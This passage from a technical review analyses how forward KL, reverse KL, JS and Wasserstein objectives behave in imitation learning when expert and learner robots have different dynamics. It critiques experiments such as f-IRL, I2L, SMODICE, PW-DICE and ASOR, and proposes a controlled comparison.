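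In larger experiments, Ke and colleagues compared reverse KL with JS on six MuJoCo tasks. They generated the demonstrations with reinforcement learning, so each expert had one mode, and the experiments don't test how the divergences handle several. Both methods got stuck until the researchers mixed some of the true reward into the training signal, with a weight of 0.2. Reverse KL then reached a higher return on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and the two were similar on Humanoid, Reacher and Walker. With the added reward, the learner was no longer purely imitating, so it is hard to say how much of the advantage came from the divergence. The experiments also matched states and actions together, and they did not include forward KL.

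Ke and colleagues prefer reverse KL, but they warn that their estimator may need exponentially many samples to be accurate, because the function it has to learn, −1/u, is unbounded as u approaches zero. The value of u is close to zero in states the learner visits much more than the expert does, and new dynamics are likely to produce such states.

### A target half outside the arm's reach

In the Reacher task, Ni and colleagues replace the expert with a hand-written target density. A two-jointed robot arm moves in a plane for 30 steps, and the distribution of its fingertip positions should match the target. The arm's segments are 0.10 and 0.11 long, so the fingertip can reach a disc of radius R = 0.21, except for a tiny hole in the middle.

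One target is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ = 0.05 centred at (−0.21, 0). The other is an equal mixture of two such Gaussians, centred at about (−0.148, −0.148) and (−0.148, 0.148). All three centres lie exactly on the edge of the disc. A straight edge through the centre of a Gaussian would cut off half of it, and the disc curves away from the centre, so it cuts off slightly more. The share of each Gaussian outside the disc is

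$$\frac{1}{2}\left[1 + e^{-x} I_0(x)\right] \approx 0.548, \qquad x = \left(\frac{R}{\sigma}\right)^2 = 17.64,$$

where I₀ is a standard special function, the modified Bessel function of order zero. More than half of each target is therefore out of reach. Ni and colleagues do not discuss this, and they probably intended only a simple goal-reaching task, but it turns the experiment into a test of unreachable expert states.

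If the fingertip could jump anywhere in the disc, the best match under all three divergences would be the target cut off at the disc's edge and rescaled. Its reverse KL to the full target would be −log 0.452, or about 0.79, and its JS would be about 0.24. The real arm also has to travel from its starting position, so the lowest values it can reach are higher.

Ni and colleagues report that f-IRL with forward KL beat the baselines on forward KL, and that f-IRL with JS beat them on reverse KL. They do not single out the reverse KL version on either measure. If each divergence produced its own compromise, the reverse KL version should score best on reverse KL. If they all led to the same cut-off target, small differences in training could determine which version scores best. The published result fits the second explanation better, but it consists of smoothed training curves and a comparison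 with baselines, so it can't establish that the three versions reached the same distribution.

It does show that the infinite forward KL did not prevent training with f-IRL's exact gradient, which Ni and colleagues use here.

The measured values are harder to interpret. Ni and colleagues draw 10,000 samples from the target and keep those "within observation space", a phrase they do not define. Depending on its meaning, the lowest possible reverse KL for a fingertip that could jump anywhere in the disc is quite different:

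| What the filter keeps | Samples kept out of 10,000 | Share of kept samples out of reach | Lowest possible reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 55% | 0.79 |
| The square around the disc, single Gaussian | about 5,000 | 10% | 0.10 |
| The square around the disc, mixture | about 7,930 | 43% | 0.56 |
| Only the disc | about 4,520 | 0% | 0 |

Filtering shifts the reverse KL of every policy by the same amount, so it cannot change which method does best on that measure. But it determines whether a curve that levels off at, for example, 0.5 indicates a poor policy or an impossible result.

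Another problem with forward KL is that its estimate is finite although the true value is infinite, and it depends on the sample size. The estimator compares two distances for each target sample, one to its third-nearest neighbour among the learner's states and one to its third-nearest neighbour among the other target samples. This happens because, for a target sample outside the disc, the first distance stays above some minimum however many learner states one collects. If the filter keeps everything, ten times as many learner states would raise the estimate by about 0.548 × log 10, or 1.26, for the same policy. A reported forward KL is therefore not meaningful as an absolute number, though it can still rank policies measured with samples of equal size.

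Some of f-IRL's advantage over MaxEnt IRL on Reacher could also come from the placement of the targets, because the unreachable half may have hurt MaxEnt IRL. If each small patch has its own reward, MaxEnt IRL would spread the missing 55% of its time evenly over the disc, as it did with the unreachable state C, but exact f-IRL would not.

The outward pull from the kernel density estimate also matters a lot with this target, because about a third of the truncated single Gaussian's mass lies within one kernel width (0.02) of the disc's edge.

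### Targets for a moving point

Ni and colleagues' two other density tests use a point that can move up to one unit per step in each direction. In the first, the target is a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5 in the middle of a 4 × 4 room. Almost all of its probability mass is inside the room, and every method brought both forward and reverse KL near zero.

If the point starts in a corner and has 30 steps, as in their other point task, even this target is not quite achievable. The first step always ends in the unit square next to the corner, so the learner spends at least 1/30 of its time there, while the target has only about 0.05% of its mass there. This alone makes reverse KL at least 0.11 and forward KL at least 0.03. The states in that square are a mild case of unavoidable non-expert states, and as expected they raise reverse KL more than forward KL.

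Ni and colleagues say that the two learned rewards have the expected mode-covering and mode-seeking shapes. The target has one mode, so these terms can only describe how broadly each reward spreads around it. Both resulting policies nearly matched the target, so the difference in shape had little effect on behaviour and would matter only if somebody reused the rewards elsewhere.

The second target is uniform over a 6 × 6 room, and the point again starts in a corner. The square next to the corner should receive 1/36 of the time, or 2.8%, but the first of 30 steps already accounts for 3.3%. This excess is small, and no divergence becomes infinite because the target is positive everywhere in the room. Training with forward KL, reverse KL and JS produced similar rewards that increase with distance from the start.

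### Lines and points drawn in space

Ghasemipour and colleagues present the freedom to use targets that no policy can match as an advantage, but they test such targets only with reverse KL. Their code makes it possible to check whether a policy can match each target. A point that moves at most one unit per step has to trace a figure of eight in 120 steps and a spiral in 480. To spend the target's share of time on each part of the curve, it would need a top speed of about 0.89 units per step for the figure of eight and 0.42 for the spiral. Both speeds are within the limit, so a policy can match both targets, apart from small deviations at the start.

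In the pushing task, an arm should push an object to a goal. The target describes the three coordinates of the arm's tip and the two coordinates of the object on the table. In half of the target's samples, the tip lies exactly on a straight line from its starting position to the object. In the other half, the tip and the object are both at exactly the same point near the goal. A real arm's movements vary a little, so it has essentially no chance of meeting either condition exactly. If computed exactly, every f-divergence is therefore at its maximum for almost any policy, and the training signal has to come from the discriminator's smoothness.

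The same target also has a gap. The object starts more than 0.17 from the goal, while the samples at the goal have a standard deviation of 0.02, so only about one in 3,000 of them is more than 0.08 away. The target has almost no mass between those distances, and the object has to cross this gap to reach the goal, as with the ramp between the two rooms. If the gap had no target mass, an exact reverse KL would rule out pushing altogether, but the discriminator's clipped logits keep the penalty low enough to allow the crossing. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe the trained policy as far from what reinforcement learning achieves with the task's own reward. Without a forward KL or JS run on the same target, it is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to reverse KL.

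In a third task, a robot gripper should push a block around a table so that it covers a region evenly. Training produced policies that kept the block inside the region but distributed it differently. Reverse KL has only one best state distribution whenever its minimum is finite, so at most one of those distributions can be optimal. In a fourth task, an arm draws a wave on an imaginary cylinder. The code for the target does not show whether the arm can reach every point.

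SMM does not compare divergences, because Lee and colleagues use reverse KL throughout. Their target distributions are strictly positive, which keeps reverse KL finite but does not guarantee that some policy can match them.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also warn that a policy may never discover the disconnected modes of a target. They say demonstrations avoid this problem because a real expert produced the target, so some policy can match it. This assumes that the learner has the same dynamics as the expert. If the expert has a different body, its demonstrations can be just as impossible for the learner to match as a Gaussian centred on the edge of an arm's reach.

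## Experiments in which expert and learner have different dynamics

Several groups have trained simulated robots on demonstrations from an expert with a different body or under different physics. Ni and colleagues learned a reward on a healthy ant and reused it on a disabled one. *State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Gangwani and Peng, 2020) changed gravity, body density and joint friction. *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2022) and *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2024) used experts that are built or move differently from the learner. None of the four studies compares divergences under changed dynamics with everything else fixed, so their results don't establish whether forward KL, reverse KL or JS works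 best in this setting.

The matching divergence compares the learner with the expert. Two of the studies also use an f-divergence as a regulariser to keep the learner close to a fixed dataset. Changing the regulariser's divergence is a different experiment from changing the matching divergence.

| Study | Change in dynamics | Matching divergence | Variables compared | Matching f varied alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
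| Ni and colleagues | Learner has two legs disabled and shrunk | An f-divergence they do not name, computed on the healthy ant | States | No |
| Gangwani and Peng | Learner has half the gravity, twice the density or three times the joint friction | JS in the baselines, Wasserstein in their own method | States, or state pairs in one baseline | No |
| Ma and colleagues | Expert moves diagonally on a grid, or has an altered body | Reverse KL | States | No, only the regulariser's f |
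| Yan and colleagues | Expert ant lacks a leg, expert HalfCheetah has a short torso | Wasserstein, with reverse KL in two baselines | States, or state pairs in one baseline | No, only the regulariser's f |

### A reward from a healthy ant

Ni and colleagues learned rewards from the healthy ant, then used them to train new policies for the disabled ant. They scored each policy by the true reward for running forward.

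| What the disabled ant received | Return |
|---|---|
| The policy GAIL learned on the healthy ant | −29.9 |
| AIRL's reward | 130.3 |
| f-IRL's reward | 141.1 |
| MaxEnt IRL's reward | 145.5 |
| The true reward | 315.5 |

The disabled ant learned to crawl with its two bad legs as supports, a gait very different from the one in the demonstrations. With f-IRL's reward it earned 45% of what it earned with the true reward.

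The three learned rewards are too close to rank, especially since Ni and colleagues give no spread for these figures. They took the GAIL and AIRL numbers from the AIRL paper by Fu and colleagues, and their own run of AIRL fell short of its published result. They don't know how many demonstrations Fu and colleagues used. For f-IRL, the appendix by Ni and colleagues gives 16 demonstrations in one place and 32 in another.

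The appendix also gives a higher return for f-IRL, 232.5, which is 74% of the return with the true reward. This is the best seed with up to 50 demonstrations, and the other methods' figures are unchanged. A learned reward can therefore sometimes recover most of the performance, but this result isn't evidence that f-IRL transfers better than MaxEnt IRL. The best of several noisy runs will usually beat their average even if the extra demonstrations make no difference.

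This experiment tests whether a reward can be reused, not whether matching works under mismatched dynamics. f-IRL computed its divergence only on the healthy ant, so whether the disabled ant could reach the expert's states had no effect on the divergence. To test matching under mismatch, Ni and colleagues would have had to run f-IRL on the disabled ant from the start, using the healthy ant's demonstrations.

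The choice of f could still affect transfer indirectly. A crawling ant probably takes up postures that the healthy ant never took. Training doesn't determine the reward for those postures, so the network has to extrapolate, and different divergences might lead to different extrapolations. But Ni and colleagues do not say which f produced the 141.1, and MaxEnt IRL did about as well.

If the transfer theorem's assumptions held, there would be no loss, so at least one of them must have failed. Part of the loss occurs even without the injury, since policies retrained on f-IRL's rewards in unchanged dynamics earned only 82% of the expert's return on Ant. The drop from 82% to 45% only roughly measures the injury's effect, because the two percentages come from different versions of the ant and are relative to different reference policies.

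### Low gravity, heavy bodies and stiff joints

Gangwani and Peng trained the learner in the changed dynamics, so it did have to match an expert whose dynamics differed from its own. The expert provided a single run of 1,000 states, without actions, under the standard MuJoCo settings. The learner had the same type of body but one change in dynamics: half the gravity, twice the density or three times the joint friction. They averaged each result over eight seeds.

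The experiments compare I2L (indirect imitation learning) with two adversarial baselines: state-only GAIL, whose discriminator takes single states as input, and GAIfO, from Torabi and colleagues, whose discriminator takes pairs of consecutive states. The table gives each method's return before and after the change in dynamics.

| Change | Body | Baseline | Baseline's return | I2L's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
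| Density × 2 | HalfCheetah | State-only GAIL | 5,974 → 923 | 5,240 → 3,975 |
| Friction × 3 | Hopper | State-only GAIL | 2,130 → 810 | 2,751 → 2,084 |
| Gravity × ½ | HalfCheetah | GAIfO | 5,082 → 1,518 | 5,240 → 4,155 |
| Gravity × ½ | Walker | GAIfO | 3,122 → 2,995 | 4,107 → 3,547 |
| Gravity × ½ | Hopper | GAIfO | 2,121 → 1,683 | 2,751 → 2,566 |
| Gravity × ½ | Ant | GAIfO | 3,452 → 594 | 3,320 → 1,617 |

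The two rows for state-only GAIL are severe cases that Gangwani and Peng single out. I2L learned faster than state-only GAIL in most of the other combinations, but not all. The loss of return also varied a lot between bodies. Under low gravity, GAIfO lost 83% of its return on Ant but only 4% on Walker, where I2L lost 14% and still ended with a higher return.

Some of the loss may not come from poor imitation, because a heavier robot may be unable to run as fast however well it is trained. Gangwani and Peng trained experts directly in the changed dynamics, but used them only to check a bound in their derivation. If the table included those experts' returns as an upper limit, readers could separate the effect of a harder task from that of poorer imitation. The gap between 923 and 3,975 does not need this correction, since both learners had the same heavy body.

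The use of JS could explain GAIL's failure. If the heavy robot's states look unlike the expert's, the discriminator will classify nearly all of them correctly, and the JS signal will be almost flat where reverse KL would still reward small improvements. But a poorly tuned discriminator or too little data could also explain the failure, and Gangwani and Peng did not run state-only GAIL with another divergence, so their results do not isolate the effect of JS.

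A small change to the code would test this. In their stated objective, the policy's reward is −log(1 − D), which is the JS signal up to a constant. Replacing it with log D − log(1 − D) would give the reverse KL signal with the same discriminator. HalfCheetah would suit the comparison because its episodes always run to full length, so adding a constant to the reward makes no difference.

### Imitating the learner's own best runs

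I2L trains the policy to imitate a buffer of the learner's own most expert-like trajectories instead of comparing the policy directly with the expert. It replaces the buffer's contents as better trajectories appear.

A network called a critic is trained to give high values to expert states and low values to states in the buffer. A limit on how quickly its output can change between states makes the largest achievable gap between its average values on the two sets equal to the Wasserstein distance between them. Each trajectory's score is the critic's average value over its states, and a new trajectory replaces the lowest-scoring of the five in the buffer if it scores higher.

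The learner recorded its own actions in these trajectories, so AIRL, which needs actions, can train the policy to imitate them. A simple inequality justifies the detour. If a reward function r changes by at most L per unit of distance, then for any buffer distribution ρB,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_B}[r] - L\,W_1(\rho_E, \rho_B),$$

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance. Moving the buffer's mass onto the expert's cannot lower the average reward by more than L times the distance moved. Gangwani and Peng derive this for state-action pairs but measure the distance over states alone, because the demonstrations have no actions.

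In this design, the f-divergence only compares behavior produced under the same dynamics. AIRL compares the policy with trajectories that the same body has already produced, so the policy can reach the states it has to imitate and can match them closely. Only the critic compares the learner with the expert, by measuring how far apart their states are.

I2L's results don't isolate the effect of replacing JS with Wasserstein, because I2L also differs from state-only GAIL in its buffer, its use of the learner's actions and its policy reward. Training a policy directly on the Wasserstein critic, or ranking the buffer with a JS discriminator, would have helped to separate these causes, but Gangwani and Peng ran neither experiment. They found, however, that using the expert's actions doesn't help. GAIL and AIRL with expert actions generally did worse than I2L, as one would expect when the same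 action has different effects for expert and learner.

They also varied the buffer size on HalfCheetah in low gravity. A buffer of one trajectory worked well, and a buffer of 50 did only slightly worse than the usual five. One good trajectory of a running gait contains nearly everything the learner needs. A task like the one with two rooms and a ramp would need more than one, because a single trajectory either stays in room A or goes to room B and cannot represent a mixture of the two.

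### Reverse KL with a separate regulariser

Ma and colleagues study offline imitation, in which the learner cannot act during training. It has a few expert states and a fixed dataset of transitions from its own dynamics. Their algorithm, SMODICE, aims to minimise reverse KL between the learner's and the expert's states. Measuring that directly would require new samples from each policy, so SMODICE minimises an upper bound instead. With ρO for the dataset's distribution, the bound is

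$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi(s) \,\|\, \rho_E(s)) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\rho_O(s)}{\rho_E(s)}\right] + D_f(\rho_\pi(s,a) \,\|\, \rho_O(s,a)).$$

The first term amounts to a fixed reward, log(ρE/ρO), which is high in states that are more common under the expert than in the dataset. The second term, the regulariser, discourages the learner from leaving the dataset. The bound holds when the regulariser is KL or any f-divergence at least as large. With KL, the right side exceeds the left by the average KL between the learner's action choices and the dataset's.

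Ma and colleagues use both KL and chi-squared as the regulariser. They suggest that alternatives to KL may be more stable, because the KL version requires the logarithm of an average of exponentials. Both versions use reverse KL to compare the learner with the expert. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues describe SMODICE as minimising a general f-divergence from the expert, which makes it easy to mistake a comparison of regularisers for a comparison of matching divergences.

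The regulariser can still change the policy a great deal. Suppose the wheeled robot's expert spends 1% of its time on the ramp, so that reverse KL sends the robot to room B in 36% of episodes. Suppose also that the offline dataset goes to B in only 5% of episodes, and that only states after the robot has chosen a room are counted. With KL as the regulariser, the dataset's distribution cancels and SMODICE's objective still gives 36%. With half the chi-squared divergence, which Yan and colleagues say SMODICE uses, it gives 16%. If the dataset had gone to B in half of its episodes, the two regularisers would have given 36% and 35%. The difference comes from the dataset, though it could be mistaken for greater caution about the ramp in the chi-squared version.

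Half the chi-squared divergence also violates the bound in some cases. For example, if the learner avoids the states that make up half of the dataset and visits the rest twice as often as they appear in the dataset, KL is 0.69 but half the chi-squared divergence is 0.50.

SMODICE's theory assumes that the dataset covers every state the expert visits. If the dataset comes only from the learner's dynamics, this assumption rules out expert states the learner can't reach, because no policy could have recorded them. Ma and colleagues say that only the theory requires the assumption. This seems right for unreachable states, because the learner and the dataset have no mass there, so neither term of the bound includes them. Unavoidable non-expert states are harder to deal with, because the dataset contains them but the expert's data do not, which makes the exact reward −∞.

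### An expert that moves diagonally

Ma and colleagues test SMODICE in a small gridworld where the expert can move diagonally but the learner can only move horizontally and vertically. The learner trains on data from a random agent, and they report that SMODICE finds the policy with the smallest divergence from the expert's states.

If the expert moves only diagonally, the learner has to cross a cell beside the expert's path to get from one cell on the path to another. Exact reverse KL is then infinite for every policy that leaves the starting cell, so if the learner can wait in that cell, the policy that minimises it never moves.

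Reverse KL ranks the learner's policies more sensibly under any realistic estimate of the expert's density. Suppose the goal is five diagonal steps away, both agents stay there after arriving, and the discount factor is 0.99. The learner needs ten steps, five of which end in cells beside the expert's path, and spends about 4.8% of its discounted time in those cells. If the estimated expert density in each one is one in a million, reverse KL is 0.39 for walking to the goal and 4.6 for staying at the start. Walking to the goal still has the lower reverse KL if that density is as low as 10⁻³⁰.

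Here reverse KL's infinite penalty is mostly harmless in practice, because the learner spends little time in non-expert states and gains a lot by crossing them. With the ramp, however, the same small floor nearly stops trips to B, because the learner spends a third of each trip on the ramp and the alternative is a room where the expert spends 40% of its time. The share of time the learner spends in non-expert states therefore matters more than whether it visits any.

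In the gridworld, the learner can reach every cell on the expert's path but can't make any of the expert's diagonal moves. The two agents therefore have no pairs of consecutive states in common until both reach the goal. This is a problem for algorithms that compare such pairs, including GAIfO and LobsDICE, a relative of SMODICE that minimises reverse KL over state pairs. Comparing pairs preserves information about direction, but it can make a match impossible even when the learner can reach every individual state.

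### Experts with a missing leg or a short torso

Yan and colleagues adopted SMODICE's settings for their locomotion tests. The experts include an ant with an amputated leg and a HalfCheetah with a much shorter torso. In the slides for a talk on their paper, Ma and colleagues describe SMODICE as the most robust method with mismatched experts.

Yan and colleagues then compared SMODICE with their own method, PW-DICE, which minimises the Wasserstein distance between the learner's and the expert's state distributions. PW-DICE optimises both a policy and a plan for moving the learner's distribution onto the expert's. The transport cost depends on the state that probability is moved from and the state it is moved to. Two regularisers keep the plan and the policy close to the available data.

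PW-DICE's cost combines a term based on SMODICE's log-ratio reward with a learned distance between states. The distance treats two states as close if the dataset's trajectories lead from one to the other, so a near miss is penalised less than a distant one. Without the learned distance, and with suitable regulariser weights, PW-DICE reduces to SMODICE. In an ablation on the standard tasks, costs with only one of the two components failed.

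Yan and colleagues' training curves show that, with the altered experts, PW-DICE was generally more robust than SMODICE, LobsDICE and ORIL (an offline method that trains on a learned reward) on both bodies. This suggests that a learned distance helps, but PW-DICE also uses different regulariser weights and a slightly different log-ratio, so the distance may not explain the whole gain.

These tests are probably easier than they look. The learner's dataset contains a million random transitions and 200 runs by a good policy on the learner's own intact body. The good runs make up about a sixth of the data. The learner only has to give them enough weight rather than discover how an intact ant runs, so the reward only needs to rank them above random movement. Gangwani and Peng's learner had no such examples and had to find a gait by trial and error.

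Return is also a poor measure of matching in this setting. An ant that copied an amputee expert perfectly would limp, while one that ran well on four legs would get a higher return but match the expert less closely. A high return shows that the method found useful behaviour, but not that the state distributions were close.

### What the chi-squared ablation varies

Yan and colleagues also replaced KL with half the chi-squared divergence in both of PW-DICE's regularisers, and performance on MuJoCo became much worse. They convincingly attribute this to the weights PW-DICE uses when it copies the dataset's actions to get its final policy. Under KL the weights grow exponentially with an action's estimated advantage, but under chi-squared they grow only linearly, so good and bad actions get similar weights and the resulting policy is too random.

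This helps in choosing a regulariser, but it doesn't show whether chi-squared is a good way to compare learner and expert, because both versions used the same matching loss. The ablation also appears to use the standard tasks, where expert and learner have the same body.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to comparing matching divergences, though Yan and colleagues don't present it that way. They generated random decision problems with 20 states and four actions, and set the distance between two states to 0 if they were identical and 1 otherwise. This makes the Wasserstein distance equal to total variation, which is an f-divergence. One version of PW-DICE had no regulariser, so it minimised total variation exactly, while SMODICE minimised its bound on reverse KL.

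The expert and learner had the same real dynamics, but the learner planned with transition probabilities estimated from between 10 and 10,000 samples. Its model was wrong to varying degrees, which is a mild form of mismatch. Total variation gave lower regret (the shortfall in reward relative to the expert) than SMODICE, and its advantage grew as the dataset got larger and the model more accurate.

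SMODICE's regulariser probably explains most of this gap. The policy that generated the dataset chose uniformly among four actions. A learner that copied the deterministic expert exactly would have a reverse KL of zero, but SMODICE's bound with a KL regulariser would still include a penalty of log 4, or about 1.39, because the learner chooses actions differently from that policy. More data makes the model more accurate but does not remove this penalty. PW-DICE did about as well with weak regularisers as with none, which fits this explanation.

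The ranking also depended on the expert. When Yan and colleagues used a highly random expert, PW-DICE did poorly on total variation itself, which they attribute to PW-DICE's more deterministic policies. So even this comparison does not separate the effect of the divergence from the effects of the regulariser and the estimated model.

### An experiment that would isolate the divergence

The simplest useful experiment would repeat the ant transfer with f-IRL, once each with forward KL, reverse KL and JS on the healthy ant, and report the three returns separately. This would test whether the choice of f affects how well the rewards can be reused.

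To test how the choice of f affects matching under mismatch, the learner has to be trained in the changed dynamics. f-IRL would also suit this test, but the experiment should use its exact gradient at least once, because the version that mixes in expert trajectories is biased when the learner cannot reach some expert states. The demonstrations, discriminator, smoothness penalty, clipping range, episode length and tuning budget should be the same for every f.

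The changes in dynamics should test the two support failures separately. A speed limit on a simple vehicle would test expert states that the learner cannot reach, and the diagonal gridworld would test non-expert states that it cannot avoid. Each task also needs a run with unchanged dynamics, so that an ordinary difference between the algorithms' scores is not mistaken for an effect of the mismatch.

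It would make sense to start with a problem small enough to solve exactly, such as the two rooms and the ramp, where the theory predicts how often the learner should go to B under each divergence. The entropy bonus would shift these predictions, so its weight would have to be small or included in the calculation. If the trained policies did not match these predictions, a difference between divergences on the ant would reflect optimisation more than the objectives.

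For each trained policy, the researchers should report several measures:

- all three divergences from the expert, whichever one the policy trained on, next to the lowest achievable value where they can calculate it;
- the share of time in states the expert never visits;
- the true return, next to the return of a policy trained on the true reward in the same changed dynamics.

They should also choose checkpoints without looking at the true return.

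Three seeds would not be enough. In f-IRL's runs on the healthy Ant, the standard deviation of the return was usually between about 290 and 450 but sometimes above 1,000. By the standard normal approximation, detecting a difference of 500, about a tenth of the typical return, with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 10 seeds per divergence if the standard deviation is 400 and about 63 if it is 1,000. With three seeds and a standard deviation of 400, only differences of around 900 or more would be likely to be detected.

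## Changing the target or the distance instead of the divergence

If the expert and the learner have no states in common, every f-divergence takes its maximum value whatever the learner does. One response is that f-divergences are unsuitable when the dynamics differ, and that the designer should change something other than the generator, such as the distance between states, the demonstrations, how the reward handles the dynamics, or how the state is described.

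### A learner that stops short

Suppose the states are points on a line. The expert stands at 10, and the learner can stop at any point x from 0 to 7. Wherever it stops, forward and reverse KL are infinite, JS is log 2 and total variation is 1, so none of them favors stopping at 7 over stopping at 0. The Wasserstein distance is 10 − x, which falls at a constant rate from x = 0 to its minimum at x = 7, so even a learner at 0 gets a useful signal.

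Minimizing the Wasserstein distance can also give a different policy from minimizing an f-divergence when the distributions overlap. Suppose the expert spends 70% of its time at 5 and 30% at 10. By the earlier conditioning result, minimizing any strictly convex f-divergence with a finite minimum keeps the learner at 5 all the time. The Wasserstein distance is smaller if the learner spends 70% of its time at 5 and 30% at 7 (0.9 instead of 1.5), although the expert never stops at 7. Spending time at 7 is better only if it achieves part of what the expert achieves at 10.

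### Walls, cliffs and the ramp again

Now suppose there is a wall at 8, and the expert got round it through a doorway that is too narrow for the learner. The route through the doorway branches off the line at 3 and reaches the goal at 10 after another 12 units. From 7, the route is 16 units long, because one has to walk back to 3 first. If the learner is delivering a parcel that a person will carry the rest of the way, 7 is the worst place to stop.

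Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, report a similar limitation of their method. It assumes that nearby starting points have similar best returns, which can be false when an obstacle separates them. A distance measured along routes would solve the problem here, but it would have to come from the expert's movements. PW-DICE learns its distance from the learner's data, and none of the learner's trajectories lead to 10.

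A cliff causes a different problem. Suppose the safe ground ends at 7 and the learner's brakes are slightly unreliable, so it overshoots on half of its attempts. If it aims for 7, it falls half the time. If the state records only horizontal position, those falls even bring it closer to the expert. The inequality that Gangwani and Peng use to justify I2L's Wasserstein critic assumes that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. L is enormous at a cliff edge, so the inequality guarantees almost nothing there.

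A well-chosen distance can nevertheless express something that no f-divergence can. Return to the robot that can reach room B only by a ramp. Let each room be 1 unit from the stairs and the ramp δ units from the stairs, and measure every other distance by way of the stairs. If the learner goes to B in a share x of episodes, the Wasserstein distance is

$$W_1 = \frac{5}{3}\,|x-0.6| + \frac{\delta x}{3}.$$

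The best x is 0.6 if δ is below 5 and 0 if it is above 5. A designer can therefore give a harmless ramp a small δ from the stairs and a ramp full of forklifts a large one. But the designer still has to know which ramp is dangerous, and near δ = 5 a small change in δ can switch the best x between 0.6 and 0.

### Restricting the target to accessible states

A second approach keeps the divergence and removes unreachable states from the target. Xue, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, study learning from data collected under several dynamics. They call a state globally accessible if some policy can visit it under each of those dynamics. Their target is the state distribution of an optimal policy, restricted to these states and rescaled.

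If the only dynamics are the expert's and the learner's, this target is q, the conditioned distribution from the earlier proof. With more than two dynamics, the target excludes every state that at least one body cannot reach. For example, if the group includes a wheeled robot that cannot climb stairs, a legged robot would learn nothing from the expert's time on them.

In exact calculations, conditioning the target hardly affects the best policy. For any learner confined to the reachable states,

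$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E) + \log m,$$

where m is again the share of the expert's time in those states. The two sides differ by a constant, so reverse KL ranks all policies as before. The same is true of forward KL without its infinite constant. In the ramp example, the best x under JS moves only from 0.46 to 0.45. Reverse KL still keeps the learner in room A, because conditioning removes the stairs from the target but does not add the ramp.

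The practical benefit is greater, because some algorithms train directly on expert samples. In the earlier example with an unreachable state C, MaxEnt IRL left the learner lying on the floor 10% of the time. Without the samples from C, the learner would settle at q.

Mistakes in the filter are not equally harmful. If the designer wrongly keeps an unreachable state, the best match stays the same in theory, although algorithms such as MaxEnt IRL may suffer. If the designer wrongly removes a reachable state, no divergence gives the learner a reason to visit it. In the example where the expert spends 40% of its time in A and 30% in B, removing B makes staying in A a perfect match for the filtered target.

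### How ASOR estimates accessibility

Xue and colleagues' algorithm, ASOR (Accessible State Oriented Policy Regularization), is added to ordinary reinforcement learning, so it also uses the task's true reward. From each batch of recorded states, it selects those with both high estimated value and high estimated visit counts. It then trains a discriminator ω to tell the selected states from the rest and adds a multiple of log ω(s) to the reward.

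ASOR uses the visit counts as a proxy for accessibility. In small simulated tasks, it estimates them from the disagreement among several models that predict the next state, assuming that the models agree where they have plenty of data. In large tasks, it uses the error of a network trained to predict a fixed random function. Both methods measure familiarity, so a state that the learner could reach but has not yet learned to reach looks inaccessible. In a gridworld with lava, Xue and colleagues found that states far from the start had lower estimated counts, which fits this concern.

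Their theory uses JS and bounds the loss of return when the learner stays close to the restricted target, but it doesn't justify the filter. The theorem assumes that whenever one set of dynamics allows a step from s to s′, every other set allows some short path from s to s′. These paths can be joined, so every state reachable under one set of dynamics is reachable under all of them, and the filter has nothing to remove. The proof also assumes that some policy's state distribution equals the target. If the learner needs extra steps through other states, as in the diagonal gridworld, such a policy may not exist.

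The bound is also loose. The best return in the lava gridworld is about 1, but with a discount factor of 0.99 and the constants Xue and colleagues give for it, the bound allows a loss of 6 even when the match is perfect.

The evidence for the filter therefore has to come from experiments. Xue and colleagues added ASOR to MAPLE, an offline method, and combined data from standard MuJoCo bodies, bodies three times as heavy, and bodies in a medium ten times as dense. The table gives normalised scores averaged over four datasets per body, with four seeds each.

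| Body | MAPLE alone | With ASOR | ASOR without visit counts | ASOR with a random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Hopper | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The visit counts matter only on Hopper, where dropping them removes the whole gain. A random split on Hopper does worse than no filter. SRPO, an earlier method that assumes every state is equally accessible under all dynamics, averages 0.40 over the three bodies, and ASOR averages 0.45. These results are modest evidence for filtering, because nobody measured which states the changed bodies could not reach.

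### Weighting whole demonstrations

Cao and Sadigh's method filters demonstrations instead of states. They train an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that leads from one state to another, and use it to make the learner follow each demonstration in a simulator. A demonstration gets a feasibility weight of 1 if the learner stays close to it, 0 if the learner ends up far away, and something in between otherwise. They multiply this weight by a second one based on the demonstration's return, which is not available in ordinary imitation learning.

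Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, replace the inverse dynamics model with a policy trained by reinforcement learning to track the demonstrations. If d_t is the distance between the learner and the demonstration at step t, the weight is

$$w = \exp\!\left(\frac{-\sum_t \gamma_f^{\,t}\, d_t - C}{\sigma}\right),$$

where γ_f is a discount factor, C is the highest value of the negative sum over all demonstrations and σ sets how sharply the weight falls. State-based GAIL then trains on pairs of consecutive states, drawn more often from demonstrations with high weights. The matching divergence is therefore still nominally JS.

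Weighting whole demonstrations can give a better target than conditioning on states. The car that cannot turn left at the tree could not match the conditioned distribution, because that distribution still includes the approach-road states from the left-hand runs. If the designer discards those runs, a learner that drives at a steady speed and always turns right matches the new target exactly.

The same procedure does badly with the two rooms. Every demonstration that ends in B uses the stairs, so a strict filter discards them all, and the remaining ones never leave A. The learner can match those perfectly under every divergence, but it delivers nothing to B, which is the same result reverse KL would have given without the filter. Cao and colleagues assign one weight to the whole trajectory because they consider the rest of a demonstration useless if one segment is far from feasible. That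 is reasonable when the learner has to follow the demonstrated route, but not when it can take a different one.

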